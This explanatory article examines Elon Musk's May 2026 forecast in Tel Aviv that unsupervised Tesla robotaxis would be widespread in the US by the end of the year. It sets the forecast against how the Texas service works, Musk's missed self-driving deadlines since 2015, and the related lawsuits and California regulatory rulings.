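# Elon Musk's May 2026 forecast in Tel Aviv of wider driverless Tesla deployment

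## How does Tesla's robotaxi service work, and what does "unsupervised" mean?

Tesla Robotaxi is the American carmaker's ride-hailing service, which uses self-driving cars. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in every car. In January 2026 Tesla began running some cars with only riders inside. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a conference in Tel Aviv on 18 May 2026 that such cars would probably be widespread in the United States by the end of the year. About 30 were operating at the time, all in three Texas cities.

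Tesla also sells driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD) to ordinary owners, who still have to watch the road. A Tesla that steers itself is therefore not necessarily driverless, so an increase in such cars would not by itself confirm the forecast.

The main comparison is Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs robotaxis with no human driver. In a letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who was questioning the industry about its remote staff, Waymo reported more than 3,000 cars in six US cities and over 400,000 paid trips a week.

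### A ride from request to drop-off

The rider opens the Robotaxi app, enters a destination and sees an estimated fare and waiting time. The destination must lie inside the geofence, the boundary of the service area shown on the app's map. Once the rider confirms, a car drives itself to the pick-up point and waits for seven minutes. According to Tesla's online rider guide, *Robotaxi*, the rider then checks the licence plate against the app, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps "Start Ride".

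During the trip, the rider can adjust the temperature or music, ask the car to pull over, or call a support agent through the touchscreen. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* says that a car that detects a collision should stop in its lane, turn on its hazard lights and open a voice call with support staff, who call 911 if nobody answers. At the destination, the car parks and flashes its hazard lights while the rider gets out, then drives itself to a charging station or parking lot to wait for the next booking. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence for the two-seat Cybercab, which joined the Austin service in September 2026. The other cars are Model Y SUVs.

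Tesla's geofence covers far fewer roads than the company says its cars can handle. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual for police and fire crews dated 27 April, lists all public roads, from freeways to rural roads, by day and night and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength winds. But Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences*, published the same month, reported that the service still shut down when it rained.

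The boundary can also change temporarily. When a police officer or firefighter phones Tesla about a road closure, Tesla blocks robotaxi service within 1,000 feet of the spot for about an hour, or longer if the caller asks.

### Cameras without lidar or radar

Musk has said that the robotaxis run an improved version of the FSD software in customers' cars, and Tesla's owner's manual explains roughly how that software works. Cameras on all sides of the car film its surroundings. An onboard computer processes the images with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and builds a model of the road and the objects on it. It uses that model to choose the car's steering and speed. The software also uses maps, but it relies mainly on the cameras. The manual's chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes how the Tesla responds when a car ahead backs out of a driveway. The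 Tesla slows or stops, and if the other car then halts partway into the lane, the Tesla goes around it if there is room.

Tesla designed its robotaxis to detect sirens by sound, pull over when a police car follows with its lights on, and obey clear hand signals from officers.

Like Tesla's cars, Waymo's have cameras, but they also have lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. A camera produces a flat image, from which the software has to work out distance. *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day* (Hetzner, 2025) describes the tradeoff in relying on cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla already fits them and the computer to every car it builds, so a software update could in principle turn a large number of cars into robotaxis overnight. Musk stressed that the first Austin cars were "unmodified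 Tesla cars coming straight from the factory". Critics answer that a camera-only car has no other type of sensor to fall back on when its cameras fail, and that regulators may refuse to approve it.

Tesla has since shown that camera-only cars can complete public trips with nobody in the front seats. Establishing how rarely they fail takes far more driving. Musk's larger idea of adding customers' cars to the service also remained untried. Tesla stated in its April 2026 manual for first responders that it owned and operated every robotaxi.

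### What remote staff can do

Humans can still be involved in a trip when the driver's seat is empty. Tesla has remote assistance staff in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, and described their work in a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026. They monitor a queue of help requests from cars and riders, and software assigns them to cars that need help. They can talk to the passengers, send the car guidance, change its path or destination, unlock its doors, restart its systems, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

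In teleoperation, a remote employee drives the car, whereas in remote assistance the employee only advises its software. Tesla allows teleoperation as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The employee can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph. Waymo gives its remote agents less control. They answer requests from the car's software, which can reject their answers. Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

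The speed limits on the direct control that Tesla describes mean that a remote employee can rescue a stranded "unsupervised" car but cannot steer one out of a collision at 40 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, also cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond connection lag can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and more than 5 metres at 40 mph. Tesla gave Markey no figure for its own lag.

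It is less clear how closely Tesla's staff watch the cars between help requests. Tesla told Markey that its operators do not connect to vehicles at will and give support only when needed. But Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin with only a handful* described the cars without monitors as remotely supervised, which suggests something closer to constant watching. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Tesla gets help once a week or several times a trip. Waymo did report having about 70 agents on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Tesla named its two centres but did not say how many people work in them.

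### Who has to watch the road

The different Teslas are easiest to tell apart by who, if anyone, in the car is responsible for watching the road and intervening.

Tesla sells the software to customers as FSD (Supervised). "Supervised" means that the driver must pay attention throughout and be ready to take over. Tesla tells owners in the Model Y manual, "You are driving Model Y at all times." A cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Drivers who ignore repeated warnings lose the software for the rest of the trip, and after five such "strikeouts" they lose it for a week. When the software cannot steer, a chime sounds and the driver must take the wheel at once.

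Engineers place such systems on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. FSD (Supervised) is Level 2, which *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes as "You drive, you monitor." TechSpot still put the customer software at Level 2 in August 2026. The name Full Self-Driving suggests much more automation than that, and it has caused much of the confusion.

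Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area is also Level 2, although passengers book it through an app. A Tesla employee sits behind the wheel with FSD (Supervised) running. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service* state that Level 2 does not mean the vehicle is autonomous. Totals for Tesla's robotaxi fleet sometimes still include these cars.

A robotaxi with a safety monitor is easy to mistake for a driverless car. The monitor is a Tesla employee who can intervene if something goes wrong. When the Austin service opened, monitors sat in the front passenger seat, so from the pavement the car appeared to have no driver. The caption on a news photograph from the first day described the car as "driverless". Tesla told Markey that it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, although for seven months of that time the public rode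 only with a monitor on board.

In an "unsupervised" car, no one inside is responsible for watching the road, and any remote staff work from outside the car. Tesla classes its robotaxi system as Level 4, which means the system does all of the driving within a limited service area and never requires a person in the car to take over. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, gives a "local driverless taxi" as an example. A geofenced car can therefore qualify as Level 4, since only Level 5 requires a car to drive everywhere. But Tesla assigned the level itself, and SAE levels describe whether a person or the system is meant to drive, not how well the system drives.

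With nobody in the car responsible for driving, the software must also handle failures that FSD in a customer's car can hand over to the driver. Tesla designed the robotaxi to flash its hazard lights rapidly and try to pull over at the nearest safe place when it has a hardware or connection fault. Because supervised FSD can rely on a driver, its large number of users is weak evidence of how soon the same cars could drive unsupervised.

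### From Austin to Dallas and Houston

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) reported 10 or 12 cars in a limited area, with an employee in each car's passenger seat and more staff monitoring remotely. Rides ran from 6 a.m. to midnight and could not go to the airport, according to Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*. The service area started at about 20 square miles and grew in steps to roughly 245 by spring 2026.

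The monitors stayed in the cars long after the first service map had changed. In December 2025 Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars with no one in them, and on 22 January 2026 he posted that public rides without a monitor had begun. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote in a post quoted by Claims Journal (2026) that only "a few" cars in the fleet would run without monitors at first and that their share would rise over time.

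InsideEVs noted that a rider's video appeared to show a second Tesla following one of those first robotaxis, and The Drive reported that the cars behind carried safety monitors. Moving the monitor to a chase car was still a real step, because a person there cannot reach the robotaxi's brake, but Tesla was plainly not yet ready to let the cars drive unaccompanied. According to Electrek, remote monitoring seemed to have replaced the chase cars by the spring. The cars without monitors operated in a smaller zone inside the Austin geofence, while most of the fleet still had an employee aboard, by then in the driver's seat.

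Dallas and Houston followed on 18 April 2026. Tesla announced them with little more than two maps and a short video, and did not say how many cars there were or whether they would carry monitors. Electrek guessed that they would. But the video showed a Model Y with no safety driver, as Miami Herald's *Tesla Adds Two Unsupervised Robotaxi Cities as It Pushes Beyond EVs* (2026) pointed out, and Tesla's report to shareholders, *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), later listed both launches as unsupervised. The new service areas were small. Houston's covered about 25 square miles, a tenth of Austin's, and Dallas's centred on the suburb of Highland Park. In the Bay Area, the only other place where Tesla offered rides, an employee stayed behind the wheel.

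## What did Musk say in Tel Aviv in May 2026?

Musk made the forecast on Monday 18 May 2026, in a live video interview at the Samson International Smart Mobility Summit, a transport technology conference. He said that Tesla already had some cars running in three Texas cities with no people inside and no safety monitors, and that such cars would "probably be widespread in the US by the end of this year". He did not give a number of cars or name any other state.

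### A video call from Austin at 2:30 a.m.

Israel's Ministry of Transport and Road Safety hosted the two-day summit at the Expo Tel Aviv exhibition centre. Musk had planned to attend in person as guest of honour in March, but the organisers postponed the event because of the war with Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *Elon Musk lauds Israeli innovation as ‘No. 1 in the world’* (2026). At the end of April, Globes' *Elon Musk to visit Israel next month* (2026) reported that he would still attend on the new date. By the eve of the summit, the organisers thought he was unlikely to come. He had confirmed only for March and had just been in China with President Trump, and CTech's *Musk’s Israel visit in doubt as smart mobility summit opens* (2026) reported that he was expected to send a recording instead.

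Musk appeared live from Austin, where he said it was about 2:30 a.m. (10:30 a.m. in Tel Aviv). CTech's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Daniella Gera-Margaliot, a deputy director general at the transport ministry, questioned him from the stage. Jewish News' *Elon Musk* is almost certainly wrong in describing a recorded message and placing the event on Sunday, the summit's first day. According to Ynetnews, the transport minister, Miri Regev, joined the conversation at the end and thanked Musk for taking part so late at night, which she could not have done with a recording.

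Musk apologised for staying away and said he was busy with the stock market launch of SpaceX, his rocket company. The Media Line (2026) reported that Regev said the security situation had prevented the trip. Both reasons may be true, but Musk mentioned only SpaceX.

Most of the interview was about self-driving. Musk also predicted that intelligent robots would one day outnumber people, and that their work could make the economy 10 or even 100 times bigger.

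### His words on Texas and the end of the year

Musk said that in three Texas cities Tesla already had "some vehicles" running with "no people inside" and without safety monitors, according to Electrek's *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US* (2026). He forecast that they would "probably be widespread" by the end of the year.

This description of Texas was accurate if "some" means about 30. The cars did carry riders, so the Ynetnews paraphrase, "no people inside as safety monitors", is closer to what Musk must have meant than "no people inside".

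Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on X, shared video of the interview there the same day. The longest printed version of Musk's sentence is in *Elon Musk on Tesla Robotaxi* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. It starts with "I think" and ends with the hope that the cars would come to Israel too. Basenor gives the deadline as "by this year" and Electrek gives it as "by the end of this year", but both mean by 31 December 2026.

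Other small discrepancies suggest that the exact wording in any one report may not be reliable. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Drops Massive Hint About Upcoming SpaceX IPO at Mobility Summit* (2026), using a transcript shared by an account called What's Up Tesla, quotes Musk as saying "I would be there in person, but". Ynetnews printed "I wouldn't be there in person, but", which makes little sense. The word "probably" is better supported, since Electrek and Basenor both quote it, Ynetnews keeps it in paraphrase, and CTech has "likely".

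Reuters gave the remark its widest circulation but also changed it. Its correspondent Steven Scheer wrote in a short first dispatch that Musk expected cars without humans to become "more widespread" later in the year, and in the next sentence that their operation "would expand nationwide this year". The longer version, *Tesla's Musk expects widespread use in US of cars without human monitors*, kept both phrases.

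Neither phrase is a quotation, and they imply very different amounts of expansion. Adding two cities would make the cars "more widespread" than they were in May, whereas "nationwide" suggests service from coast to coast. Musk's own word falls somewhere between them. The "nationwide" sentence also leaves out his "probably", which makes the forecast sound more certain than it was.

Some other outlets made the forecast sound even more certain. The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Predicts Driving Your Own Car Will Be 'Rare'* (2026) reported that Musk expected a nationwide rollout by the end of the year. In a Korean newspaper, Kim's *Musk Says Human Driving Will Disappear Within 10 Years* (2026) quoted him without the word "probably". Translation may explain that omission. Tesla's safety monitors are people, so translation may also explain why CTech quoted Musk as saying the cars ran without "safety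 monitoring systems".

A fair check of the forecast should therefore use "probably be widespread" and leave "nationwide" to Reuters.

### Whether he admitted problems with the service

Musk does not admit in any of the published accounts that the robotaxi service was working badly. The complaints in the longer Reuters report (long waits, times when no car was available, drop-offs far from the destination) came from Reuters reporters who had tried the service. They tested it in Austin over three weeks in April, before the summit (Star-Telegram, 2026). Readers could easily attribute the complaints to Musk because they appear between two of his predictions. Scheer's shorter dispatch does not contain them, so they appear to be background that Reuters added when it expanded the story.

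Ynetnews covered the interview in the most detail and reported no such admission. Electrek did not report one either, although its article criticizes Musk's record on self-driving dates at length and an admission would have supported that criticism.

According to Tesla North, Musk defended Tesla's reliance on cameras when asked about the main hurdles to spreading self-driving technology around the world. The question gave him a chance to raise the problems he had described to investors weeks earlier, when he said that complex intersections, bad road markings and weather were slowing the release of unsupervised driving for customers' cars.

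The caution Musk expressed in Tel Aviv was about robots. "We always want to be a little paranoid," he said of their safety, and he called a "Terminator" scenario unlikely but "not impossible". NDTV's *Elon Musk Predicts 90% Of Travel Will Be Autonomous In 10 Years* (2026) also reported that he acknowledged risks from advanced AI and robotics, but it mentioned none in Tesla's ride service.

### "Steady progress" and a tenfold gain in safety

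Musk said Tesla was making "steady progress" towards self-driving cars that are available everywhere. He defended the camera-only design by saying that the software is meant to drive as a person does. Anna Michlin, a vice president of the Israeli lidar maker Innoviz who was also at the summit, disagreed. She told The Media Line that safe self-driving needs cameras, radar and lidar together, because each works well in conditions where another is weak. Both she and Musk have a commercial interest in the question.

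He also said the car "feels like it is sentient" and that the feeling grows as the software improves. That may honestly describe a smooth ride, but it doesn't show how often the car would crash with nobody watching the road.

Musk called the path to cars that drive more safely than people "very clear". He expected Tesla's approach to become "at least an order of magnitude safer than humans driving", or at least ten times safer. The press accounts give no date for this and no measure of safety. A tenfold reduction in crashes per mile would not necessarily mean a tenfold reduction in deaths.

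Electrek accused Musk of contradicting himself because, it said, he had claimed on X six weeks earlier that FSD was "already" ten times safer. But the post, dated 6 April and reproduced by EVBase (2026), puts the tenfold gain in the future, as Musk did in Tel Aviv. He wrote that Tesla's self-driving saves many lives and that "the statistics are unequivocal", then continued, "Even when we improve safety 10X", arguing that families would still sue Tesla over the people who died. Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026) kept the words "even when Tesla improves safety 10X" in its account of the post, but its headline presented the gain as current. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals unfortunate truth of Tesla Full Self-Driving development*, a far friendlier article, called the improvement "projected".

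Musk nonetheless made large claims that spring about how safe FSD already was. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Amplifies Tesla FSD Safety Data as 7x Safer Than Humans* (2026) reports that on the same day in April he reposted a claim that FSD was roughly seven times safer than the average US driver. Later that month, he told investors on the call that the current version was "significantly safer than human" driving, according to Electrek (2026).

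Other people at Tesla did use the figure of ten. In a letter published in June by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal attributed the words "10x safer" to Tesla's chief financial officer and the chair of its board. They credited Musk with a chart showing "85% less crashes", or just under seven times fewer. Electrek also wrote that Musk and other executives "repeatedly" claimed up to ten times, so he may have used the figure on another occasion.

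The claims of seven times safer now and ten times safer later are consistent with each other. But the present-day figures are for FSD (Supervised), so they measure the software and human driver together and cannot show how the software performs alone.

### Ninety per cent of all driving

Musk's longest-range prediction was that AI would control "probably 90% of all distance driven" in five years "and certainly 10 years from now", Reuters reported. In Ynetnews, he called the ten-year date "my guess". He said driving one's own car would by then be "quite a niche thing".

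Globes' *Elon Musk* (2026) and NDTV's *Israel Is Number One In World In Innovation* (2026) reported the figure as 90% of all vehicles. Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably share a source, perhaps a statement from the organisers. CTech quoted Musk as saying "all transportation". But Reuters, Ynetnews and The Western Journal all have him speaking of distance driven, in almost the same words, so he probably said that. A 90% share of distance is easier to reach than a 90% share of vehicles, because a robotaxi can work all day while a private car stands parked. If a self-driving car covered five times the yearly distance of a human-driven one, about 64% of cars would have to be self-driving to account for 90% of the distance.

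Even Electrek agreed that most driving would be autonomous within five to ten years, or by sometime between 2031 and 2036. That prediction covers every company's cars, and it could come true even if driverless Teslas were still confined to Texas at the end of 2026.

### Three readings of "widespread"

Musk did not say how many cars he had in mind, in how many states, or who would own them. The ownership question is hard to settle because in the same interview he discussed both Tesla's own robotaxis in Texas and FSD, the software he hoped Israelis would soon try. He was unsure whether Israel had already approved FSD. Globes quoted Regev as saying that her ministry was promoting it. If Israel approved only the supervised form, Israelis would not be getting what Tesla was running in Texas.

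Journalists differed on what Musk expected to become widespread. Electrek's headline refers to "unsupervised FSD", which could include customers' cars. *Teslas Musk expects widespread use in US of cars without human monitors*, the Reuters story as published by The Standard in Hong Kong, describes "the service" as expanding. The robotaxi service is the more natural reading because Musk began with the cars in Texas. Privately owned Teslas should still count if they drive with nobody responsible for watching the road.

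On the loosest reading, the forecast would come true if Tesla carried members of the public, with no safety monitor, in at least one state besides Texas by 31 December. This roughly matches "more widespread" in Reuters' opening sentence. A permit alone would not be enough. Tesla had held a ride-hailing permit in Arizona since November 2025, Reuters noted, but six months later it was still running driverless cars only in Texas. The Bay Area service would not count either, because an employee sits at the wheel.

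A stricter reading is that people could book a driverless Tesla across much of the country, in many large cities and several regions. A few extra cities in the South would not be enough. The fleet could still be small, since ten cars in each of 30 cities would total only 300. Of the three readings, this is the closest to ordinary English, because "widespread" describes how far something has spread more than how much of it there is.

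On the most demanding reading of Musk's forecast, driverless Teslas would become a routine part of American traffic. He had predicted use on that scale in 2025, when he forecast hundreds of thousands to over a million self-driving Teslas by the end of 2026. None of the accounts from Tel Aviv reports that he repeated the number. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in February, far below that number, and Tesla would have needed about a hundred times its May fleet to match Waymo.

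"Probably" applies to all three readings. In the same interview, Musk used weaker words for other hopes, saying that SpaceX "might" develop a reusable launch system during the year and that the driverless cars would "hopefully" reach Israel. He was therefore rating wide use in the United States as more likely than not, though he gave no percentage. Missing the date would not by itself prove that the estimate was unreasonable when he made it. His earlier self-driving forecasts, many of them just as confident, are a better guide to how far to trust his "probably".

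## Which self-driving dates had Musk missed before 2025, and what followed?

Musk missed every major deadline he set for self-driving Teslas between 2015 and 2024, usually by years. One group of investors sued over his statements and lost. A second investor suit and a suit by buyers of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software were still open in late 2026. California's motor vehicle regulator also found Tesla's marketing of its software misleading.

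### The forecasts and their outcomes

In September 2013 Musk told the Financial Times that Tesla should manage "90 per cent of miles driven within three years", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, a timeline of his statements up to April 2019. He used the same percentage in Tel Aviv almost 13 years later, but for the share of all driving done by AI.

In December 2015, Musk predicted that within two years Tesla would have a car that could drive itself in any condition and on any road (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*).

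The table lists that forecast and the main ones that followed. The quotations from the 2016 press conference and the Twitter posts come from *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), Judge Rita Lin's order in the FSD buyers' suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Most of the other quotations come from Electrek's list of Musk's missed dates. "Summon" is a Tesla feature that brings an empty car to its owner.

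| Date and venue | What Musk forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, Fortune interview | "complete autonomy" within two years | End of 2017 | Customers' cars still needed a driver watching the road |
| January 2016, Twitter | "summon should work anywhere connected by land & not blocked by borders" | January 2018 | Tesla did not deliver it |
| October 2016, press conference | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Tesla never staged the drive |
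| 2017, TED talk | A drive from California to New York with "no controls touched at any point" | "November or December" 2017 | Tesla never staged the drive |
| 2018, shareholder call | The cross-country drive within "three to six months" | 2018 | Tesla never staged the drive |
| April 2019, investor event | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis until June 2025 |
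| May 2019, Twitter | The cross-country drive "this year", for everyone with FSD | End of 2019 | Tesla did not deliver it |
| July 2020, video message to an AI conference in Shanghai | "basic functionality for level 5 autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | Customers' cars were still Level 2 in 2026 |

In May 2017 Musk wrote that the cross-country drive was "just software limited" and still on for the end of the year. Two years later, when it still hadn't happened, he wrote that Tesla "could have gamed" the trip in 2018, presumably by preparing the software for that one route. He implied that Tesla had preferred to wait until every FSD owner could do the same.

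In 2015 Musk thought Tesla needed two years. In 2018 he thought it needed at most six months, and in 2019 he estimated about 20 months for the robotaxis. If Tesla had understood how much work remained, each estimate should have been shorter than the last.

According to Electrek, Musk kept making such forecasts every year from 2022 to 2024. *Elon Musk predicts Tesla cars will be able to self-drive* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that in October 2024 he predicted Teslas would be able to drive themselves for an entire year. At that point, no customer's Tesla could legally or safely do so for a single trip without a driver paying attention.

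### Why he expected a million robotaxis by 2020

Tesla could not have built a million dedicated robotaxis in under two years. To reach that number, Musk was counting cars that Tesla had already sold or was about to sell. They had cameras and, from early 2019, a new onboard computer called Hardware 3. He expected an update to turn them all into robotaxis once the software could drive without supervision, and owners could then let their cars carry passengers when they weren't using them.

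This made the forecast close to all-or-nothing. A company that builds a fleet car by car may miss its target and still have half the cars it wanted, but Tesla would have no robotaxis if its software was not ready, as was the case at the end of 2020.

The first obstacle was Tesla's software, which never became reliable enough for the company to let owners stop watching the road. Tesla did put Hardware 3 into millions of cars between early 2019 and early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). It could also send those cars updates, which is how it distributes FSD.

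Regulators could have blocked the plan even if the software had been ready. In an August 2025 order, Judge Lin cited evidence that Tesla had not applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California, its largest US market. Cars at those levels can drive without constant supervision, and Tesla had to apply before the state could approve them.

The hardware also proved inadequate. Musk had said in October 2016 that every new Tesla had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy". Tesla then introduced a more powerful computer with Hardware 3, and in 2023 it started fitting Hardware 4, which has another new computer and cameras with a wider view. On a call about Tesla's 2024 results, Musk said the company would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer for customers who had bought FSD. He called the job "painful and difficult" and said he was "kind of glad" that few people had bought the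 package.

In April 2026, Musk told investors that cars with Hardware 3 could not drive unsupervised, Bloomberg Law reported. He outlined options for compensating their owners. By his account, then, a software update alone could not have turned the cars Tesla was selling in April 2019 into robotaxis.

### "But I get it done"

Musk has defended his record by saying that he delivers, but late. In April 2019 he said, "But I get it done. And the Tesla team gets it done," in remarks that Inverse published with its timeline.

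Some of Musk's critics think he never believed the dates and used them to push up Tesla's share price. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* rejects that theory, arguing that he believed what he said, and asks why someone with his expertise would have believed it. If he was sincere, he was wrong by years despite having the best possible view of Tesla's progress, so his confidence is poor evidence that a date is realistic.

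By the start of 2025, Tesla's FSD could steer on city streets as well as highways and respond to traffic lights and stop signs. New cars in California were driving themselves a little over a mile from the production line to the truck pickup area, but that route was on Tesla's own property. On public roads, every Tesla still needed a driver ready to take over, a need Musk had been promising to remove since 2015.

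The argument that Musk is late rather than wrong became stronger in January 2026, when Tesla began carrying the public in Austin with only riders in the car. That was eight years after his first deadline for full autonomy. He had promised cars that could drive on any road in any condition, but these worked only in part of one city.

Many customers, such as those who bought FSD with a Hardware 3 car in 2019, own cars that, by Musk's own account, will never drive unsupervised unless Tesla changes the hardware. Hudson Labs (2026) lists 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and the day of the Tel Aviv interview, and records whether each came true on time and, separately, when, if ever, it came true. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026), published a month after that interview, described his predictions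 as off for about a decade and added that "they continue to be off".

This record is a good reason to distrust Musk's dates, though a little less so for the Tel Aviv forecast than for the earlier ones. Before 2025, he was predicting driverless operation, which Tesla had never done in public. By May 2026, Tesla was running driverless cars on a small scale and he was predicting a much larger deployment, though expansion can also take far longer than planned.

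### Why the first investor suit failed

American securities law treats companies' mistaken forecasts more leniently than their false statements about the present. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a "safe harbor" that can protect a forecast if the company gives meaningful warnings about what might go wrong.

Tesla had relied on this rule before. In 2017 it said it would soon be making 5,000 cars a week, and investors sued when it fell short. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Tesla in January 2021, even though factory staff had told Musk that the target was unreasonable. The law firm Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) explains that the rule can protect a goal, even one that includes assumptions based on present facts.

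Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the first big investor suit over self-driving on 30 September 2024. Thomas Lamontagne had filed it in February 2023 over statements that Musk, Tesla and others had made since 2019, and two funds for Oakland County employees later led it, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that the judge found most of the statements to be protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when made.

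The investors also had to show that Musk knew his claims were wrong. They pointed to his close involvement in Tesla's work and his profit of nearly $34 billion from selling Tesla shares over the four years. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the judge found that hands-on management did not prove he knew more than he disclosed, and that the sales did not show he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense.

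The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025 (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*) and refused to reconsider the following month. *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the investors had failed to allege falsity or the required state of mind. The case ended before trial, so no jury weighed evidence on whether Musk believed his dates.

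A newer suit is before Judge Robert Pitman in Texas. Denise Morand filed it on 4 August 2025 on behalf of people who bought Tesla shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day the Austin service opened. She alleged that Musk and two finance chiefs had concealed "significant risk" in the self-driving technology, CFO Dive reported. The investors amended their complaint in February 2026, and Tesla asked on 20 April for the court to dismiss it, according to the quarterly report that Tesla (2026) filed that month. *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports Tesla's argument that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California. No decision on Tesla's request appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

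### The buyers' suit over hardware

FSD buyers can make a different argument, because Tesla's website stated from October 2016 to August 2024 that the cars it was selling had the hardware needed for full self-driving. That claim described the cars as sold, so a buyer can test it without waiting for a deadline.

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in early 2017 for two packages on a new Model S, including $3,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD). He says he was misled by the statement about hardware and by Musk's promise that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. He and four other owners sued in September 2022. A year later the court sent the other four to private arbitration, which Tesla's sales contracts can require. LoSavio continued alone and asked to represent other buyers in a class action.

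Judge Lin agreed in August 2025, but only for the hardware statement and only for certain Californians who had paid for FSD and were free to sue in court. She left the cross-country promise, Musk's best-known missed forecast, out of the class case because too few buyers were likely to have seen it. Musk had made the promise four times, and one of his posts drew only about 300 responses. With the promise excluded, the judge never had to decide whether it was misleading.

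Tesla noted that its website also warned that self-driving depended on software validation and regulatory approval. Lin answered that a buyer could accept the warning and still believe the car had the right hardware. She added that the warning might even have led buyers to blame regulators for the delay, although Tesla had never submitted the features for approval.

Tesla won on appeal on 16 October 2026, when three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the class order because the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the hardware statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges did not rule on whether the statement was false, and LoSavio's case remains pending. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to let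 them proceed as a group. No answer appears to have been reported by early December.

This setback matters because few people will pay for their own lawsuit to recover several thousand dollars. But the substance of the buyers' case is now stronger, because Musk's admission about Hardware 3, which came eight months after Lin's order, concerns the claim they say was false.

The largest award against Tesla came from a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% at fault. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which would leave Tesla owing about $243 million. Tesla appealed in March 2026. The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned how the technology worked and how the driver used it, so the jury did not rule on Musk's dates.

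### California's ruling on "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating Tesla's self-driving claims in 2024, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla wrote in its April 2026 report that, to its knowledge, no agency had found wrongdoing in any ongoing investigation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, did find a violation. It had accused Tesla in November 2023 of advertising its driver-assistance features as if they made a car autonomous. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website that described a system designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

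An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. Electrek (2026) reported that the judge said Tesla's choice of names belonged to an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days.

According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV accepted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently put on hold the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing within the deadline, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective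 Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla would keep both licences.

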